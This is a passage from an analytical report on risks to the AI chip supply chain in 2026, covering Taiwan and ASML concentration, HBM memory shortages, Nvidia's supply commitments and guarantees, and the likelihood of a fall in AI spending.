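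The index counts companies, so it doesn't measure the risk of production being concentrated in one place. Akimitsu reports that 92 per cent of leading-edge processor manufacturing is in Taiwan. At the start of 2026, less than 5 per cent of TSMC's leading-edge production came from Arizona, and Kundojjala and colleagues don't expect the American factories to reduce the dependence on Taiwan much before 2028.

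The index also leaves out how soon buyers would notice a failure, which differs greatly between ASML and TSMC. If ASML stopped delivering machines, factories could keep using the ones they have as long as they had spare parts and technicians. AI chip output would stay steady for months, but new factories would stand empty and output would stop growing within a year or two.

If a war or blockade stopped production in Taiwan, chip shipments would fall within weeks, because much of the packaging takes place there too. Suppose the stoppage lasted for all of 2027 and AI chip designers got 8 per cent of the chips they would otherwise have bought. The world's total AI computing power would grow from the equivalent of 53 million H100s to about 60 million, rather than to the 135 million or so implied by the recent trend. AI companies could keep running today's models on the chips they already have,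 but by the end of the year they would have less than half the computing power they had expected.

Chip designers could not soon replace TSMC's Taiwanese production elsewhere. Kundojjala and colleagues cite an estimate that moving Apple's chips to another foundry would cost $2–5 billion in redesign and testing alone. In a Taiwan crisis, every designer would try to move at once, and Samsung's and Intel's factories are far too small to serve them all. TSMC is considering sites in Texas, and its talks with Elon Musk's Terafab project could give it capacity there or elsewhere, but neither has produced a factory yet.

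Memory falls between these cases. If the largest HBM maker lost half its output for three months, the world would lose about 28 per cent of its HBM in that period. The other two makers have little spare capacity, and AI chip designers have to test each maker's memory before they can use it.

### How losses spread from supplier to customer

Economists have used natural disasters to study this kind of spread. A company's sales and its supplier's often fall together because both face weak demand. An earthquake or flood hits a supplier for reasons unrelated to its customers, so a later fall in the customers' sales is better evidence that the damage spread. Barrot and Sauvagnat used this approach in 2016 and, as Akimitsu summarises it, found large losses among the affected suppliers' customers, concentrated where the input was specific and hard to replace. HBM and TSMC's wafers fit that description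 much better than helium, which many producers sell in the same form.

In *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk*, Hur and Samtani (2026) tried to forecast how shocks spread through the chip industry. They built a network of 15,186 companies in 89 countries, linked by 33,725 supply, ownership and headquarters ties, and added company accounts, trade figures, news events and disasters for each quarter from 2010 to 2024. Their model passes information along each type of tie separately. Information about a direct supplier affects a company's forecast in the same quarter, and information about that supplier's own suppliers affects it a quarter later.

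The model was trained on the first 48 quarters of data from 116 chip companies, adjusted on the next six and tested on the last six. Its average error in predicting changes in revenue one quarter ahead was 23.6 per cent lower than the best alternative's. Its lead in predicting profitability was larger two quarters ahead than one quarter ahead, as one would expect if losses take time to move along the supply chain.

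This is evidence that links between companies provide useful warning signs, but it doesn't measure how much of a supplier's loss reaches its customers. The test period, mid-2023 to the end of 2024, also fell during a boom in AI spending. The test included only 116 companies with complete accounts for 15 years, which excluded any that had failed.

### Do other buyers make AI's supply safer?

One view is that a supplier with many kinds of customers withstands shocks better. Suppose AI orders and all other orders vary independently, each typically by 20 per cent from year to year. If a foundry gets half its revenue from each, its total revenue typically varies by only 14 per cent. If AI makes up 90 per cent, the total varies by 18 per cent, so most of the protection from having varied customers is lost.

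AI and phone orders may offset each other. In 2026 AI demand drove up memory prices, which reduced phone sales. If AI demand fell, memory would get cheaper and some phone buyers would return. But a recession or a large rise in interest rates could reduce both kinds of orders at once.

Surges in demand from markets that share AI's suppliers now affect AI much less than they used to. Gamers and cryptocurrency miners could once drive up prices for AI researchers, but phone makers facing a rush of orders would now have to compete for chips with AI companies that can pay more and that TSMC favours.

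When production itself fails, other buyers can even protect AI, because they lose their supply first. S&P Global's *Helium supply risk re-emerges as a strategic threat to advanced semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) considers the greatest danger of a long helium shortage to be a gradual move of scarce capacity to the most profitable chips, not a shutdown. That would hurt carmakers more than AI companies. If output falls by a fraction L, AI had a share a of it, and AI companies outbid everyone else, the smallest possible fall in AI's supply is

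(L − (1 − a)) ÷ a,

or zero if that is negative.

| AI's share before the shock | AI's loss if output falls by 20% | AI's loss if output falls by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (N3 and N5 wafers, 2026) | none | none |
| 60% (N3 wafers, 2026) | none | 17% |
| 86% (N3 wafers, forecast for 2027) | 7% | 42% |
| 97% (HBM, late 2025) | 18% | 48% |

AI companies therefore become less protected from supply shocks as their share of the supply grows. The calculation is optimistic because contracts prevent some of these transfers and governments might reserve chips for cars, hospitals or weapons. HBM makers could in time convert some ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM, which would reduce the loss.

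Both views are right, but about different shocks. Having a variety of customers protects a supplier against weak demand from any one of them, and it lets AI companies outbid other buyers in a moderate shortage. But it doesn't create an alternative to Taiwan or ASML, so in a large physical shock the number of suppliers matters far more than the number of buyers.

### If AI spending falls after suppliers have built for it

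A fall in AI spending would reach chip production in stages. Cloud companies would first postpone data centres and order fewer chips. Nvidia would then have contracts to buy more parts than it could sell, so it would try to delay deliveries. Its suppliers would stop planning new factories, although they would finish many of those already under construction.

Nvidia has taken on much of this risk. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) puts Nvidia's total future obligations at $518 billion, including the $390 billion of supply commitments, $203 billion of which is due in the financial year to January 2028. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 per cent in the quarter to October 2026. At that margin, the products it sold that quarter cost about $29 billion to make, or $117 billion at a yearly rate.

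If sales stayed at that level, Nvidia would have agreed to buy about $86 billion more in that financial year than it needed. It could store some parts for later products, and part of the sum may pay for reserved capacity rather than goods. Even so, a surplus would appear if spending merely stopped growing.

Nvidia also guarantees some of its customers' bills, including lease payments for data centres in Ohio that OpenAI will rent for 20 years. Its maximum exposure on those leases is $105 billion, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). Its guarantees of all kinds total $118 billion, and it has not had to pay anything so far. The Ohio guarantees take effect only as each building is ready, starting in the financial year that ends in January 2029. A slump in 2027 would therefore come too early to trigger them, but a later one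 could reduce Nvidia's sales and require it to pay on the guarantees at the same time.

Other markets could use only part of the surplus. AI accounted for roughly 37 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $17 billion. If half of those orders disappeared, phone makers would have to increase their spending at TSMC by almost 90 per cent to fill the gap. Cheaper N3 wafers would attract some makers of mid-range phones, but designing new chips would take them a year or longer, so many wafers would go unsold at first.

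Memory makers could adapt more easily. HBM takes about 22 per cent of DRAM wafers. If memory makers switched half of those wafers to ordinary DRAM, its supply would rise by about 14 per cent. Assuming again that buyers respond weakly to prices, with a demand elasticity of 0.3, the price would fall by about a third. Phone and PC makers would benefit. Demand for DRAM from AI servers would also fall, which would lower the price further.

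Packaging companies have the fewest alternatives to AI customers, because hardly anyone else needs packages as large as those used for AI chips. Kinsus, which makes the base layers on which chip packages sit, plans to increase the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its present level. Nvidia also has packaging agreements with Amkor worth nearly $3 billion.

Contracts would protect suppliers for a while. The deposits and minimum prices in recent memory agreements would replace part of the lost income, provided that customers didn't go bankrupt or demand new terms. Companies that built factories based only on forecasts would have weaker protection.

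TSMC could afford to keep developing new nodes if its AI revenue fell. In the third quarter of 2026, it made an operating profit of about $27 billion after paying for research. If it had lost half its AI revenue and saved no costs, it would still have made almost $19 billion. Without any AI revenue, it would have made about $10 billion. TSMC will be less able to absorb such losses as new factories open, because it will have to depreciate them whether or not it fills them.

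Construction would probably slow long before research did. TSMC told analysts that its capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*), so its growth could return to a much slower pace. If TSMC cancelled a factory in 2027, chip supply would be lower in 2029 or 2030. If AI spending had recovered by then, a short slump would have caused another shortage.

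### How likely is a fall in AI spending?

Shares in Asian chip companies fell sharply in mid-October 2026 over fears that AI companies would slow development and that rising interest rates would make data centres harder to finance. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the broker eToro, said "chipmakers would feel it quickly" if the largest buyers slowed their spending for either reason, as The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) reports.

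On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimates that this will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days.

That estimate is about capabilities, but the effect on chip orders should be small too. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and it can use the chips it had set aside for training to serve customers in the meantime. It has separately decided to pause the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. If that pause lasts, it could affect orders more, because income from new models helps pay for chips.

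A more serious uncertainty is whether AI earns enough to justify the spending. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reviews financial theory and the evidence up to May 2026. Wang and Chen define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future income can't justify, and assess chips, data centres, AI models and applications separately. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places. The large infrastructure companies have high revenue and profits to support their value, while some privately owned AI developers and speculative data-centre projects depend on income that may be many years away. In some parts of the industry, investment has grown faster than revenue.

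This division only partly protects chipmakers, because the weaker companies also buy chips. Nvidia's data-centre sales to the largest cloud companies rose by 71 per cent in the year to October 2026, to $60.1 billion. Sales to smaller AI cloud providers, industry and other businesses nearly tripled, to $47.5 billion. If investors stopped financing the more speculative of these customers, Nvidia would lose some of its fastest-growing business even if the largest cloud companies kept buying.

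Slower growth in AI investment seems more likely than a fall. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model in which yearly investment grows by 16 per cent a year, from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. If Nvidia's production costs grew by 16 per cent from their October level, it would need about $135 billion of supplies in its next financial year, but it has agreed to take $203 billion. Investment may grow much faster than the average in the first year, but the comparison shows how much growth suppliers are now counting on.

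Orders show no sign of slowing so far. TSMC has forecast revenue of $52.3–54.3 billion for the last quarter of 2026, about 58 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TSMC also expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. A large fall in spending within the next few months therefore looks unlikely. This evidence is a much weaker guide to 2028, when many of the new factories are due to open.
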